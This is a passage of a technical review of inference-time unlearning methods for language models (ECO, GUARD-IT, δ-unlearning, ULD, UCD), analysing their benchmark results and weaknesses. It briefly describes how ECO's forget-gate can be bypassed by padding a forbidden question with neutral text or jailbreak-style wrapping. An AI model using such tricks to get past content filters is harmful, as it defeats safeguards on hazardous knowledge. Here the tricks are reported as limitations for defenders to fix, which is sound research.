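Bhaila and colleagues did not compare these scores with a retrained model's. A retrained model would have learned sentiment from more than 46,000 other reviews, so it would probably come close to the fine-tuned model, which correctly classified 96.1% of the unseen SST-2 reviews about the selected people. With the prefix, the model scored 16.1%. This is far too much forgetting for a deletion request, and it amounts to refusing to classify any review that mentions the selected people.

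The prefix also overshoots on WMDP, where it lowered accuracy on the forget questions to 5.4%. Llama-2-7B scored 26.8% before any fine-tuning, which is close to guessing. The prefix's score is presumably lower because it steers the model toward words other than the four answer letters. A weight-level method that combined gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set scored 27.2% on the forget questions and 99.4% on the retain set, so it came closer to a model that had never trained on the forget questions.

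SPUL has no gate, so the same vectors have to change the answers to some queries and leave the rest alone. On Yelp, this lowered scores by almost ten points on reviews the model should have handled as before. The retain scores also cover only examples from the same dataset, so they do not measure how the prefix would affect a conversation or a programming task.

Training the vectors requires gradients computed through the whole model, so an operator can't do it on a model rented through another company's service. It uses less memory than full fine-tuning. With 30 vectors, Bhaila and colleagues trained about 1.2 million numbers instead of 6.74 billion, and they could run SPUL on Llama-2-13B even though they lacked the hardware to fine-tune that model fully. SPUL did not reduce training time, however. One pass over the SST-2 data took about 1,020 GPU-seconds, roughly the same as for weight-level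 methods that also train on the retain set, but SPUL trained for ten passes, while the paper reports the weight-level methods after one.

The scores are sensitive to the settings. Across twelve combinations of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ on SST-2, accuracy on the retain set ranged from 85.2% to 99.2%, and the main results use the best of these. With $\alpha=1$, raising $\beta$ from 0.5 to 1 lowered retain accuracy from 99.2% to 95.7%, even though a larger $\beta$ is supposed to protect it. All the scores come from a single run, so it is impossible to tell how much of this drop is due to chance.

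Bhaila and colleagues expect that an attacker would struggle to tell whether a particular forget review was in the training data, because the model's internal representations of positive and negative forget reviews become mixed. They did not run such an attack. A reply of "unknown" to a plainly positive review would reveal to a user that the review mentions someone on the forget list.

### Damaging only the flagged questions

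Liu and colleagues call their method ECO, for embedding-corrupted prompts. It adds a gate, so most queries reach the model unchanged. The gate is a small language model, fine-tuned to estimate the probability $p_C(f\mid x)$ that a prompt $x$ falls within the forget set. If $\mathbf{e}$ stands for the prompt's embeddings, the model receives

$$\begin{cases}\text{Corrupt}(\mathbf{e};\sigma) & \text{if } p_C(f\mid x)\ge\tau,\\ \mathbf{e} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

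The threshold $\tau$ is chosen on a separate set of prompts to minimize missed forget prompts and false alarms. In the main version, the corruption adds random noise of strength $\sigma$ to the first number in each token's embedding. The model then answers the corrupted question as it would any other.

A single number, $\sigma$, is all that ECO has to learn about the main model. The target is the retrained model's score on the forget questions, which Liu and colleagues replace with an estimate $\hat v_r$. For a multiple-choice test, this can be the 25% expected from guessing. For a set of metrics $m_i$, they minimize the average gap

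$$d(\sigma)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{M}|}\sum_i\left|m_i(\sigma)-\hat v_r\right|,$$

where $m_i(\sigma)$ is the score on metric $i$ when the noise has strength $\sigma$. They do not compute gradients through the model. They measure the gap at two nearby strengths, estimate the slope from the difference, and move $\sigma$ downhill:

$$\hat\nabla d=\frac{d(\sigma_k+\mu)-d(\sigma_k-\mu)}{2\mu},\qquad \sigma_{k+1}=\sigma_k-\eta\,\hat\nabla d.$$

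Suppose the current strength $\sigma$ is 10, the test distance $\mu$ is 1 and the step size $\eta$ is 50. At strength 11 the model gets 45% of the forget questions right, a gap of 0.20 from the target of 0.25. At strength 9 it gets 53% right, a gap of 0.28. The estimated slope is $(0.20-0.28)/2=-0.04$, so the next strength is $10+50\times0.04=12$. Each step only requires running the model, so the method scales easily to very large models. Without an estimate of the retrained model's score, the operator can set $\sigma$ by hand and inspect the answers.

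Liu and colleagues prefer noise to a fixed refusal because they want the output to match the retrained model's. The noise obscures the question, so the model guesses or writes something plausible. If the gate wrongly flags a harmless question, the user gets a fluent answer based on the corrupted question, with no sign that the gate intervened.

### ECO's results

Liu and colleagues tuned the noise strength for WMDP on Zephyr-7B with 100 synthetic questions written by GPT-4, then used the same strength on every other model, 100 models in all. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly.

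| Model | Method | Biology | Chemistry | Cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | Untreated | 64.2 | 48.3 | 43.1 | 58.9 |
| Zephyr-7B | RMU (weight-level) | 29.7 | 47.1 | 28.1 | 57.5 |
| Zephyr-7B | ECO | 24.7 | 26.5 | 24.4 | 58.9 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Chat (236B) | Untreated | 76.5 | 57.4 | 48.9 | 74.7 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Chat (236B) | ECO | 23.2 | 27.0 | 23.8 | 74.7 |

ECO brought accuracy on every hazardous subject close to chance on both models with no loss on MMLU. The written instruction had not done this on either model. ECO also suppressed academic subjects without lowering accuracy on neighboring ones. On Zephyr-7B, economics fell from 58.1% to 20.6% while econometrics stayed at 47.4%, and law fell from 45.0% to 24.5% while jurisprudence stayed at 74.1%. When RMU unlearned the same subjects, jurisprudence dropped to 37.0%.

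The TOFU tests used Llama-2-7B and Phi-1.5 with all three forget sets. The variant that sets entries of the embedding to zero, instead of adding noise, reached a forget quality close to 1 in every case. Model utility did not change, because the gate did not flag any questions outside the forget set.

The copyright tests used the first Harry Potter book and BBC News articles from February 2024. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo-7B, an open model, on each text until it could reproduce passages, and used the original checkpoint as the retrained model. They then compared outputs on four measures of similarity to the protected text and averaged the differences from the retrained model, so 0 is a perfect match. ECO reduced the fine-tuned model's gap from 74.7 to 2.1 on the book and from 71.2 to 1.5 on the news articles. A weight-level method that combines gradient ascent with a KL penalty had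 a smaller gap on the book, 1.0, but lowered the general ability score from 52.6 to 47.4, while ECO left it unchanged. On the news articles, that method's gap was 6.5.

### How much of the result comes from the gate

When the gate does not flag a question, ECO does nothing. Every retain score therefore measures the gate, and unchanged accuracy on MMLU shows only that the gate rarely flagged its questions. How well the gate works depends heavily on the data Liu and colleagues had for training it.

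| Test | Forget examples used to train the gate | Retain examples used to train the gate | General benchmark questions wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | All 40, 200 or 400 forget questions | 3,600 to 3,960 questions about other authors | 0% |
| WMDP | 300 synthetic questions written by GPT-4 | 1,342 questions, mostly from MMLU | 0.7% |
| MMLU subjects | 10 to 15 questions per subject, plus synthetic ones | 270 to 275 questions from other subjects, plus synthetic ones | 2.2% to 8.7% |
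| Harry Potter | 6,819 sentences from the book | 36,209 examples from other books | 0% |
| BBC News | 2,017 article titles | 8,949 titles from other news sources | 0% |

The last column uses the calibrated threshold. For the MMLU subjects, this threshold wrongly flagged far more general questions than a plain 50% cutoff, which flagged only 0.1% to 0.2% of them. At 10 million queries a day, even the WMDP gate's 0.7% error rate would mean 70,000 silently corrupted questions a day.

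The gate with the perfect TOFU score had trained on the exact questions in the test. It missed 1.5% of forget questions that people had reworded and 7.5% of questions wrapped in text resembling a jailbreak. Training on difficult rewordings generated by a larger model lowered these rates to 0.5% and 1.75%. Liu and colleagues used titles to both train and test the news gate, so it had never trained on the kind of text a user would enter by pasting an article's opening paragraph.

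The WMDP gate at first classified questions only by their opening line, which names the subject in the benchmark's format. After Thaker and colleagues noticed this, Liu and colleagues trained a new gate on 3,000 problems generated from WMDP's training documents and on synthetic retain questions, with the subject line removed. The paper's results show some signs of mixing the two versions, and an earlier gate probably produced the headline score. One table lists 8 of 108 jurisprudence questions as wrongly flagged. Corrupting those eight should lose the model roughly four correct answers, or more than three percentage points, yet its reported jurisprudence accuracy is exactly the same as the untreated model's.

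The gate also needs examples from every part of the forget set. When Liu and colleagues trained it on 100 biology questions, 100 cybersecurity questions and only two chemistry questions, it missed 27% of the forget questions. Adding conformal prediction, which flags any question the gate cannot confidently classify as safe, lowered the miss rate to 12.5% but raised the share of general questions wrongly flagged from 0.3% to 8.4%.

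The contribution of the noise depends on the benchmark. If the gate misses a share $m$ of the forget questions, the model answers those with its usual accuracy $a$. If its answers to the rest are guesses, its overall accuracy is

$$m\,a+(1-m)\times0.25.$$

The synthetic WMDP gate missed 0.9% of the questions. If the models answer the flagged questions at chance, their biology accuracy would be about 25.4% for Zephyr-7B and 25.5% for DeepSeek-V2, even though DeepSeek-V2 knew much more to begin with. A gate that replaced the answer to each flagged question with a random letter would score just as well. The WMDP scores show that the noise prevents the model from using its knowledge, but they are not a reason to prefer noise to a random reply.

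TOFU and the copyright tests compare a model's outputs with those of a retrained model, so the reply that replaces the suppressed answer affects the result. The hypothetical perfect filter in the GUARD experiment failed TOFU's test because it always gave the same fixed reply. ECO's gate was no more accurate than that filter, so its much higher forget quality comes from how ECO handles the prompts its gate flags.

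Liu and colleagues also note that a user could get around the gate by hiding a forbidden question between long stretches of neutral text, because the gate reads only a limited number of tokens at the beginning or end of a prompt. They suggest checking the prompt in overlapping windows and flagging it if any window tests positive.

### Redirecting activations after a gate

Corrupting a question removes its meaning before the network processes it. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (Turani, Parraga and colleagues, 2026) leaves the question intact and changes the network's activations instead. Its method, GUARD-IT, is different from GUARD, which blocks words during generation.

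Before deployment, the operator groups the forget documents by meaning, using a small sentence encoder of 22 million parameters. The operator then runs the documents through the main model and records the average activation for each group at one layer, about a quarter of the way through the network. A similar average over the retain set gives a reference direction. When a query arrives, the encoder compares it with the center of each group. If no similarity reaches 0.55, the model runs normally. Otherwise the system averages the activations of the matching groups into a vector $\mathbf{p}$ and removes the part that it shares with the retain average $\bar{\mathbf{h}}^r$:

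$$\mathbf{v}=\mathbf{p}-\frac{\mathbf{p}\cdot\bar{\mathbf{h}}^r}{\lVert\bar{\mathbf{h}}^r\rVert^2}\,\bar{\mathbf{h}}^r.$$

It scales $\mathbf{v}$ to the typical length of an activation, giving $\hat{\mathbf{v}}$, then subtracts a fraction $\alpha$ of it from the current activation $\mathbf{h}$ and restores the original length:

$$\mathbf{h}'=(\mathbf{h}-\alpha\hat{\mathbf{v}})\,\frac{\lVert\mathbf{h}\rVert}{\lVert\mathbf{h}-\alpha\hat{\mathbf{v}}\rVert}.$$

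In two dimensions, suppose $\mathbf{h}=(6,8)$, which has length 10, and $\hat{\mathbf{v}}=(0,10)$. With $\alpha=0.2$, the subtraction gives $(6,6)$, which has length 8.5. Stretching it back to length 10 gives about $(7.1,7.1)$. The activation has turned away from the forgotten material, but its length is unchanged. Turani and colleagues restore the length because changing it can destabilize later layers.

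This method needs no training, and preparing a forget set took 1.3 to 10.6 minutes on one GPU, depending on model size. Its gate needs only the forget documents, so it is easier to build than ECO's, but it misses more forget questions. On one TOFU test it fired on 86% of the forget questions and 1% of unrelated ones, so the unmodified model answered about one forget question in seven. The operator also has to protect the stored vectors, because they come from the data to be forgotten.

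Turani and colleagues compared GUARD-IT with 16 other methods on TOFU, 12 that change the weights and 4 that do not, using Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Their main measure, memorization, combines four tests of how available the correct answer remains in the model, and a higher score means more forgetting. The retrained models scored between 0.61 and 0.65. The table shows the results for the 1% forget set, with model utility for the smallest model.

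| Method | Forgetting, 1B | Forgetting, 3B | Forgetting, 8B | Utility, 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.60 |
| Retrained | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| In-context unlearning | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.47 |
| ECO | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| GUARD-IT's gate with a refusal instruction | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| GUARD-IT | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.60 |

They report that only GUARD-IT preserved utility while scoring at least 0.80 for fluency and at least 0.53 for forgetting in all six combinations of model and forget set. Those two cutoffs are GUARD-IT's lowest scores, so it was certain to meet them. Some weight-level methods did better in certain cases. UNDIAL, which trains the model on adjusted versions of its own output scores, had a higher combined score for forgetting and utility than GUARD-IT on the 5% set with the 3B and 8B models. But it barely forgot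 anything on the 1% set with the 3B model, where it scored 0.08.

GUARD-IT passed TOFU's forget-quality test on the 1% set, with p-values of 0.77 and 0.92 for the two smaller models. It failed on the 5% set, where the values were 0.0014 and 0.0043, well below the 0.05 threshold. It handled successive requests better than weight-level methods did. Over ten requests, its combined score stayed at 0.62 for the 1B model and 0.61 for the 3B model, while half of the weight-level runs ended at zero.

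The gate preserves utility, and the activation change produces the forgetting. When the refusal instruction replaced the activation change, utility was the same but the model forgot little. When Turani and colleagues removed the gate and merged all the groups into one vector, the 1B model's utility fell to zero and the 3B model's fell from 0.67 to 0.52 on the 1% set. The comparison with refusal is weaker than it looks because the 1B model mostly ignored the instruction. It still reproduced 80% of the words in the correct answers on the 1% set, compared with 86% to 90% when untreated. A system that replaced the answer with a refusal would have hidden far more.

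Some answers also show uneven forgetting. One TOFU author's father is a florist, and the mother is a game developer. When asked about the parents, the treated 3B model gave the father's occupation as chef and the mother's as florist. The 8B model gave both correctly.

On news articles from the MUSE benchmark, GUARD-IT closely matched the retrained model on verbatim recall (19.9 against 20.8) and general utility (55.3 against 55.0). The retrained model never saw the articles but still scored 33.1 on questions about their content. GUARD-IT scored 0.7, so it removed more knowledge than the articles had contributed. It also overshot on membership inference on TOFU, lowering the area under the curve for four of five attacks from about 1.00 to about 0.25, where 0.5 is chance. An attacker who knows about the defense can reverse the attack's predictions and get about 0.75, because the treated model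 gives forgotten answers less probability than answers it never saw.

The ECO scores in the table come from a group with a competing method, and they conflict with the results in the original ECO paper. A model that behaved almost exactly like a retrained one should have scored about 0.6 for forgetting, but ECO scored between 0.08 and 0.26 across all six combinations. It also lowered the 1B model's utility from 0.60 to 0.42 on the 5% set, so the gate in this test must have wrongly flagged some questions. Liu and colleagues reported no such errors.

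The two tests used different models and different measures of forgetting, so neither result refutes the other. The noise strength may also need retuning for newer models, although Liu and colleagues found that one value worked well across the models they tried. Until someone runs ECO's own TOFU measure on the newer models, the evidence for its near-perfect forget quality comes only from Llama-2-7B and Phi-1.5, with a gate that had trained on the test questions.

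## Shifting the output probabilities with smaller models

ECO and GUARD-IT need a gate to determine when to intervene. A logit offset, a correction that smaller models compute for the large model's scores, needs no gate if it falls to zero on ordinary questions.

*Offset Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) calls its version δ-unlearning. It starts with two identical copies of a small model, freezes one and trains the other to forget. The offset is the difference between the two copies' scores.

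### The offset

For a candidate token $y$, given the question and the answer so far, the combined logit is

$$\ell(y)=\ell_M(y)+\alpha\left[\ell_{o'}(y)-\ell_o(y)\right],$$

where $\ell_M$ comes from the large model, $\ell_o$ from the frozen small copy and $\ell_{o'}$ from the tuned one. The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction.

Suppose a user asks what Carmen Montenegro writes, and the only candidate tokens are the true answer, a wrong answer and "unknown". With $\alpha=1$, the calculation looks like this.

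| | "historical" (true) | "romance" (wrong) | "unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Frozen small copy | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Tuned small copy | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Offset (tuned minus frozen) | −3 | 0 | 2 |
| Combined logit | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Probability without the offset | 94% | 5% | 2% |
| Probability with the offset | 21% | 21% | 58% |

The true answer is now no more likely than the wrong one, and the model will most often reply "unknown". The true answer's probability would be 69% with $\alpha=0.5$ and 0.2% with $\alpha=2$.

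The same rule works as a product of probabilities. A logit is the logarithm of a probability plus a constant that is the same for every token, and adding logarithms multiplies the probabilities, so

$$P(y)\propto P_M(y)\left(\frac{P_{o'}(y)}{P_o(y)}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

In the example, training cut the small model's probability for "historical" from 79% to 4%, a factor of about 0.053. Multiplying the large model's 94% by that factor gives 0.050. The other two products are 0.050 and 0.136, and dividing each of the three by their sum gives the 21%, 21% and 58% in the table.

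If the tuned copy gives the same scores as the frozen one, the offset is zero and the large model's probabilities do not change. They also stay the same if the tuned copy raises every score by an equal amount, because the softmax cancels a constant. Both copies start out identical, so the offset is zero on every question before training. Training is supposed to make it nonzero only for the forget set, but the formula does not prevent it from becoming nonzero on other questions.

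The formula comes from work on toxic language. *DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) trained an "expert" on non-toxic comments and an "anti-expert" on toxic ones, then added the difference between their logits to those of GPT-2 Large. The chance of at least one toxic text in 25 attempts fell from 52% to 13%, and the smallest expert and anti-expert did slightly better than the largest. About 650 toxic comments were enough to reduce toxicity substantially. In δ-unlearning, the tuned copy serves as the expert and the frozen copy as the anti-expert.

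### δ-unlearning against direct fine-tuning

Huang and colleagues used Llama-2-13B as the large model and Llama-2-7B as the small one, with ten TOFU authors to forget. They tried four training objectives, applying each directly to the large model and then to the small copy:

- gradient ascent;
- gradient difference, which adds ordinary training on the retain set;
- KL minimization, which penalizes drifting away from the original model's predictions;
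- relabeling, which trains the model to reply that it doesn't have the information.

The objective always applies to the combined output, but training changes only the tuned copy's parameters. Any method can forget more by damaging the model, so Huang and colleagues adjusted the learning rates until every model reproduced about as many words of the forgotten answers as the retrained model did. The table gives ROUGE-L recall in percent.

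| Objective | Trained model | Forgotten authors | Retained authors | Real authors | World facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untreated) | | 95.6 | 96.3 | 85.2 | 87.7 |
| Retraining | Large | 38.9 | 95.8 | 89.5 | 85.5 |
| Gradient ascent | Large | 38.8 | 51.2 | 52.3 | 80.2 |
| Gradient ascent | Small copy | 38.6 | 41.0 | 75.0 | 82.1 |
| Gradient difference | Large | 38.9 | 56.8 | 61.4 | 80.4 |
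| Gradient difference | Small copy | 38.1 | 53.4 | 60.6 | 83.2 |
| KL minimization | Large | 39.8 | 53.0 | 55.8 | 83.3 |
| KL minimization | Small copy | 39.6 | 46.1 | 80.4 | 84.9 |
| Relabeling | Large | 38.1 | 85.0 | 82.5 | 87.7 |
| Relabeling | Small copy | 36.3 | 72.4 | 78.7 | 86.9 |

δ-unlearning did worse than direct fine-tuning on the retained authors under all four objectives, by between 3 and 13 points. With gradient ascent, the model reproduced 41% of the words in answers it was supposed to keep, down from 96%. Huang and colleagues claim similar or stronger performance outside the forget set. That holds for world facts, and for real authors under two of the objectives, but not for the retained authors, whose questions most resemble the forgotten ones.

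Relabeling seems to do best in the table, but the relabeled model still gave the original answers it was meant to forget an average probability above 91%, compared with 15% for the retrained model. It had learned to start with a refusal, but it still favored the true answer once that answer had begun.

Huang and colleagues also varied $\alpha$ after training with $\alpha=1$. One test question concerned Hina Ameen, an invented author who writes about geology. At $\alpha=0.2$ the model repeated the memorized answer, and at 0.5 it still gave geology as the answer, in different words. At 1 it gave a fluent wrong answer, mythology, and at 2 and 5 it produced gibberish. An operator therefore can't strengthen the forgetting much just by turning up $\alpha$.

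### Training the helper to remember

The loss that gradient ascent raises, $-\log p$, has no upper limit. Once the model has stopped giving an answer, training can still raise the loss by lowering the answer's probability from one in a thousand to one in a million, and each reduction can damage something else in the model. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows this damage in a model trained to forget Isaac Newton. After ten epochs, it answered questions about Newton, Aristotle and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton by repeating the word "Christmas". Using gradient ascent to train the small copy in δ-unlearning carries the same risk.

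Ji and colleagues reverse the goals. Their method, ULD (unlearning from logit difference), trains a helper to remember the forget set and to know nothing else, then subtracts its logits from the large model's:

$$\ell(y)=\ell_M(y)-\alpha\,\ell_a(y).$$

Suppose the large model gives "physicist" a logit of 6 and "painter" 3 after "Isaac Newton was a famous", while the helper gives them 5 and 0. Subtracting $\alpha$ times the helper's logits, with $\alpha=0.75$ as Ji and colleagues used on TOFU, leaves 2.25 and 3, so "painter" becomes more likely than "physicist". On a question about Aristotle, the helper should give every token the same score, so the subtraction doesn't change the output probabilities.

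The helper minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[-\log p_a(y\mid x)\right]+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\Big[-\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v\in V}\log p_a(v\mid x)\Big],$$

where $V$ is the vocabulary. The first term can't go below zero, which it reaches when the helper predicts the forget set perfectly. The second is lowest, at $\log|V|$, when the helper spreads its probability evenly over all tokens. Training therefore settles instead of running away.

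The reversal also makes the retain set less critical. Ordinary unlearning has to protect all of the large model's knowledge using a few hundred examples of it. ULD's helper only has to avoid learning any of it, and Ji and colleagues expect this to generalize easily because the helper has never learned it. The argument is a little loose, since they build the helper from the first 8 of the large model's 32 layers, which were trained on all the data. They train only the parameters they add to these layers, fewer than 20 million, which cut training time to less than a third of the best competing method's.

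On TOFU with Llama-2-7B, ULD reached a forget quality of 0.99, 0.73 and 0.48 when forgetting 2, 10 and 20 authors, all far above the 0.05 threshold. Model utility stayed at 0.62, the same as the original model's. But recall on retained authors fell from 98% to 86% when forgetting 20 authors, a loss the utility score doesn't reflect. For every method, Ji and colleagues report results from the training epoch with the best forget quality, which an operator without a retrained model couldn't identify.

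The result depends on extra training data. Ji and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to write paraphrases of the forget set and wrong versions of its answers. They trained the helper to learn the paraphrases and to output a uniform distribution on the wrong answers. Without the paraphrases, forget quality with 20 authors fell from 0.52 to $10^{-9}$, because TOFU scores a paraphrased answer and a helper trained on only one wording can lower the probability of little else. The appendix repeats this ablation with conflicting numbers, but three of its four ULD rows are identical to rows for δ-unlearning and were probably copied by mistake.

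Subtraction can also go too far. Ji and colleagues count a reply that Newton "never existed" and was a fictional character as successful forgetting, but a model that had simply never seen his biography would not say that. Their treated model's Harry Potter continuations overlapped less with the books (4.6% by ROUGE-L) than those of the same model before it was fine-tuned on them (9.0%). General accuracy barely changed, from 66.9% to 66.85%.

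Subtracting the helper's logits can also promote nonsense tokens to which both models give very low logits. If the large model gives a stray symbol a logit of −5 and the helper gives it −20, subtracting 0.75 times −20 raises the symbol's logit to 10, above every sensible word. Ji and colleagues therefore filter tokens before subtracting, as DExperts did by keeping only the large model's most likely candidates.

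### Contrasting two helpers

Suriyakumar, Sekhari and Wilson (2025), in *UCD*, use one helper that knows the forget set and one that does not. They start from a small model that has never seen the forget set, then fine-tune one copy on the forget set ($A_{\text{corr}}$) and another on the retain set ($A_{\text{clean}}$). The name stands for unlearning via contrastive decoding, after a 2023 technique that improves text by contrasting two models' predictions. If $P_{\text{corr}}$ is the large model, the corrected log-probability, before rescaling, is

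$$\log P_{\text{corr}}(y\mid x)-\alpha\left[\log A_{\text{corr}}(y\mid x)-\log A_{\text{clean}}(y\mid x)\right].$$

This is the δ-unlearning formula with differently trained helper models. Neither has to be trained to forget anything, so the method doesn't need gradient ascent.

Suriyakumar and colleagues prove that the rule can recover the retrained model $P_{\text{clean}}$ exactly, under one assumption. For any prompt $x$ and every token $y$, the gap between the helpers must be proportional to the gap between the large models:

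$$\log A_{\text{corr}}-\log A_{\text{clean}}=m\left(\log P_{\text{corr}}-\log P_{\text{clean}}\right).$$

Setting $\alpha=1/m$ makes the subtracted term equal to $\log P_{\text{corr}}-\log P_{\text{clean}}$, so subtracting it from $\log P_{\text{corr}}$ leaves $\log P_{\text{clean}}$. For example, if the helpers' preference for a forgotten answer is half as strong as the large model's ($m=1/2$), $\alpha$ has to be 2.

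The proof is short because the result follows almost directly from the assumption. The operator also picks one $\alpha$ for all prompts, so the result requires $m$ to be the same for every prompt. If $m$ ranged from 0.5 to 2, an $\alpha$ of 1 would remove half of the unwanted preference on some questions and twice the right amount on others. Suriyakumar and colleagues offer the proposition as an intuition and list the lack of stronger guarantees among the method's limitations.

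The UCD paper tests the method on Llama-2-13B with 7B helper models. On BBC news articles from MUSE, UCD came closer to the retrained model than any of the weight-level methods tested.

| Method | Verbatim recall | Questions on forgotten articles | Questions on retained articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 21.0 | 38.1 | 46.2 |
| UCD | 20.5 | 36.4 | 43.9 |
| Negative preference optimization with a retain loss | 1.0 | 28.8 | 34.3 |
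| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Negative preference optimization trains a model to disfavor the answers it should forget, with a gentler loss than gradient ascent. UCD was the only method that removed the articles without removing more than they had contributed, but it needed the right strength. At $\alpha=0.5$ the model still reproduced 26.9% of the text, and a membership test showed almost as much leakage as in a barely treated model.

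On TOFU, UCD passed the forget-quality test when it had to forget 10 authors, and it had higher utility than the retrained model. With Llama-2-70B as the large model and 13B helpers, utility was about 62%, compared with 45% for retraining. Suriyakumar and colleagues credit contrastive decoding, which others have found to improve text. But the retrained models may simply have been poor. In the 13B test, the baseline model, apparently the retrained one, reproduced only 41% of the words in the retained authors' answers, while the retrained 13B model in Huang and colleagues' test reproduced 96%. UCD's clean helper had also been trained on those answers, so the formula could add its knowledge to the large model's.

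### One formula with different results

*Divergence Decoding* (Merchant and Levy, 2026) compares several of these methods on Llama-3.1-8B with 20 TOFU authors to forget. Its own method uses the same formula with two 1B helpers, one trained on all 200 authors and the other on the 180 retained ones, both by ordinary fine-tuning. If one helper had been trained on the forget set alone, as in UCD, the two would have differed in the amount of training data as well as its content, because TOFU's retain set is nine times as large. A second variant ranks tokens by how much the helpers' scores differ and suppresses the top few. In the table, higher is better, the privacy score measures how closely the model resembles a retrained one under membership tests, and the combined score is the harmonic mean of the other three.

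| Method | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 0.01 | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Retrained | 0.53 | 0.98 | 1.03 | 0.78 |
| δ-unlearning | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| ULD | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| ECO | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Negative preference optimization | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Merchant and Levy, linear ($\alpha=1.5$) | 0.56 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
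| Merchant and Levy, ranked | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.85 |

δ-unlearning forgot the authors but ruined the model. Ji and colleagues had seen something similar in 2024, when utility in their rerun of it fell to between 0 and 0.59 with 10 authors to forget. Both groups were testing a rival to their own method, and Ji and colleagues had to rewrite the code themselves. Still, the linear variant differs from δ-unlearning only in the helpers and in $\alpha$, so the way the operator trains the helpers seems to matter far more than the formula. The ranked variant's 0.85 beats the retrained model's 0.78 only because it forgets more than retraining does, which is overshooting.

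ECO also did much better in Merchant and Levy's tests than in those by Turani and colleagues. Merchant and Levy searched for a suitable noise strength, so their better result supports the suspicion that ECO needs retuning for newer models.

### What it costs and what the operator needs

The helpers run for every token, even in answers unrelated to the forget set. Merchant and Levy estimate that two helpers with $n$ parameters each increase the computation of a large model with $N$ parameters by a fraction $2n/N$, and timings on more than 1,200 combinations of models came close to that. Two 1B helpers add 25% to an 8B model, and two 13B helpers add 37% to a 70B model. Huang and colleagues' pair of 7B models more than doubles the computation of a 13B model. ULD's single helper has a quarter of the large model's layers, so it adds roughly a quarter.

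Users would hardly notice the delay if the smaller models ran in parallel on other processors. Merchant and Levy measured a slowdown below 0.1% in most configurations. The operator still pays for the hardware. Suriyakumar and colleagues could train their 70B setup on two 48 GB graphics cards, whereas gradient ascent needed eight 141 GB cards. But running their setup took four of the 141 GB cards, while a fine-tuned model needs one.

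An operator can avoid this by training the large model to imitate the corrected output, a step known as distillation. Steering costs less than distilling only while the total number of tokens processed stays below

$$e\,d\left(\frac{3N}{2n}+1\right),$$

where $d$ is the size of the forget set in tokens and $e$ the number of training epochs. For an 8B model with 1B helpers, ten epochs and a forget set of 20,000 tokens, the limit is 2.6 million tokens, which a busy service would pass within minutes. Merchant and Levy's distilled model scored 0.73, a little below the 0.78 of the steered one. But distillation is weight-level unlearning, so an operator who wants to leave the weights alone has to keep paying for the helpers.

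All the models must share a vocabulary, because the formula adds scores token by token. ULD ensures this by cutting its helper out of the large model, which requires access to the weights. Merchant and Levy matched tokens from different model families by their text, but combined scores on TOFU fell from 0.78 to between 0.44 and 0.59.

The formula also needs the large model's logits. Huang and colleagues present δ-unlearning as a method for models whose weights the user cannot see, but companies that sell access to such models rarely provide all the logits. In 2021, OpenAI's service returned the 100 most likely tokens at each step, which was enough for Liu, Sap and colleagues to steer a small GPT-3 model. As of March 2024, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) reported no known production model that returned all its logits. Companies withhold them partly for security, because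 an outsider can use them to work out part of the model. Merchant and Levy report that GPT-5-nano does not expose log-probabilities.

In 2024, OpenAI's service let users add a bias to the logits of up to 300 tokens. A customer with two trained helpers could in principle have used this bias to supply the offset without seeing any scores, but would have had to send a new request for every token. So for most hosted models, only the company running the model can use a logit offset. It could keep one large model and attach different pairs of helpers for different customers, which Huang and colleagues consider an advantage over storing several versions of the large model.

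Unlike in-context unlearning, a logit offset lets the operator delete the forget set after training. With ULD and UCD, however, the operator still has to keep a small model trained to know that data. Anyone who copied the model could question it directly, and if the forget set covered weapons, they would have a compact expert on the subject.

### What a small model cannot know

Suppose the large model has learned that Montenegro writes historical fiction, but the small helper models are too weak to learn it. Then all the helpers' scores are 1, so the offset is zero and "historical" keeps its 94%. The correction can only remove preferences of the large model that the helpers share.

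*Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues, 2023) measured how much memorized text small and large models share, using Pythia, a family of models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters trained on the same text in the same order. A model counted as having memorized a passage if it read 32 tokens and reproduced the next 32 exactly. The 1.4B model had memorized 55% of the passages that the 12B model had, and the 70M model only 20%. Even the 6.9B model had not memorized a fifth of them. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) found that when smaller models fail to reproduce a passage, they tend to continue it with text that is on topic but wrong.

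These figures probably exaggerate the problem for a deletion request. The operator fine-tunes the helper on exactly the forget set, often for ten epochs, so the helper does not have to pick that material out of a huge training corpus. Merchant and Levy's results suggest that 1B helpers learn TOFU's fictional authors well enough to correct an 8B model. The best strength was 1.5 with 1B helpers and 1.2 with 3B helpers. Under Suriyakumar and colleagues' assumption, the helpers' preferences would be about 67% and 83% as strong as the large model's, so smaller helpers would hold a weaker version of the same knowledge. But a helper can be too simple. Merchant and Levy also tried replacing the small models with tables of three-word sequences, which add almost no computation. The tables did well on some MUSE tests of copied text but failed almost entirely on TOFU.

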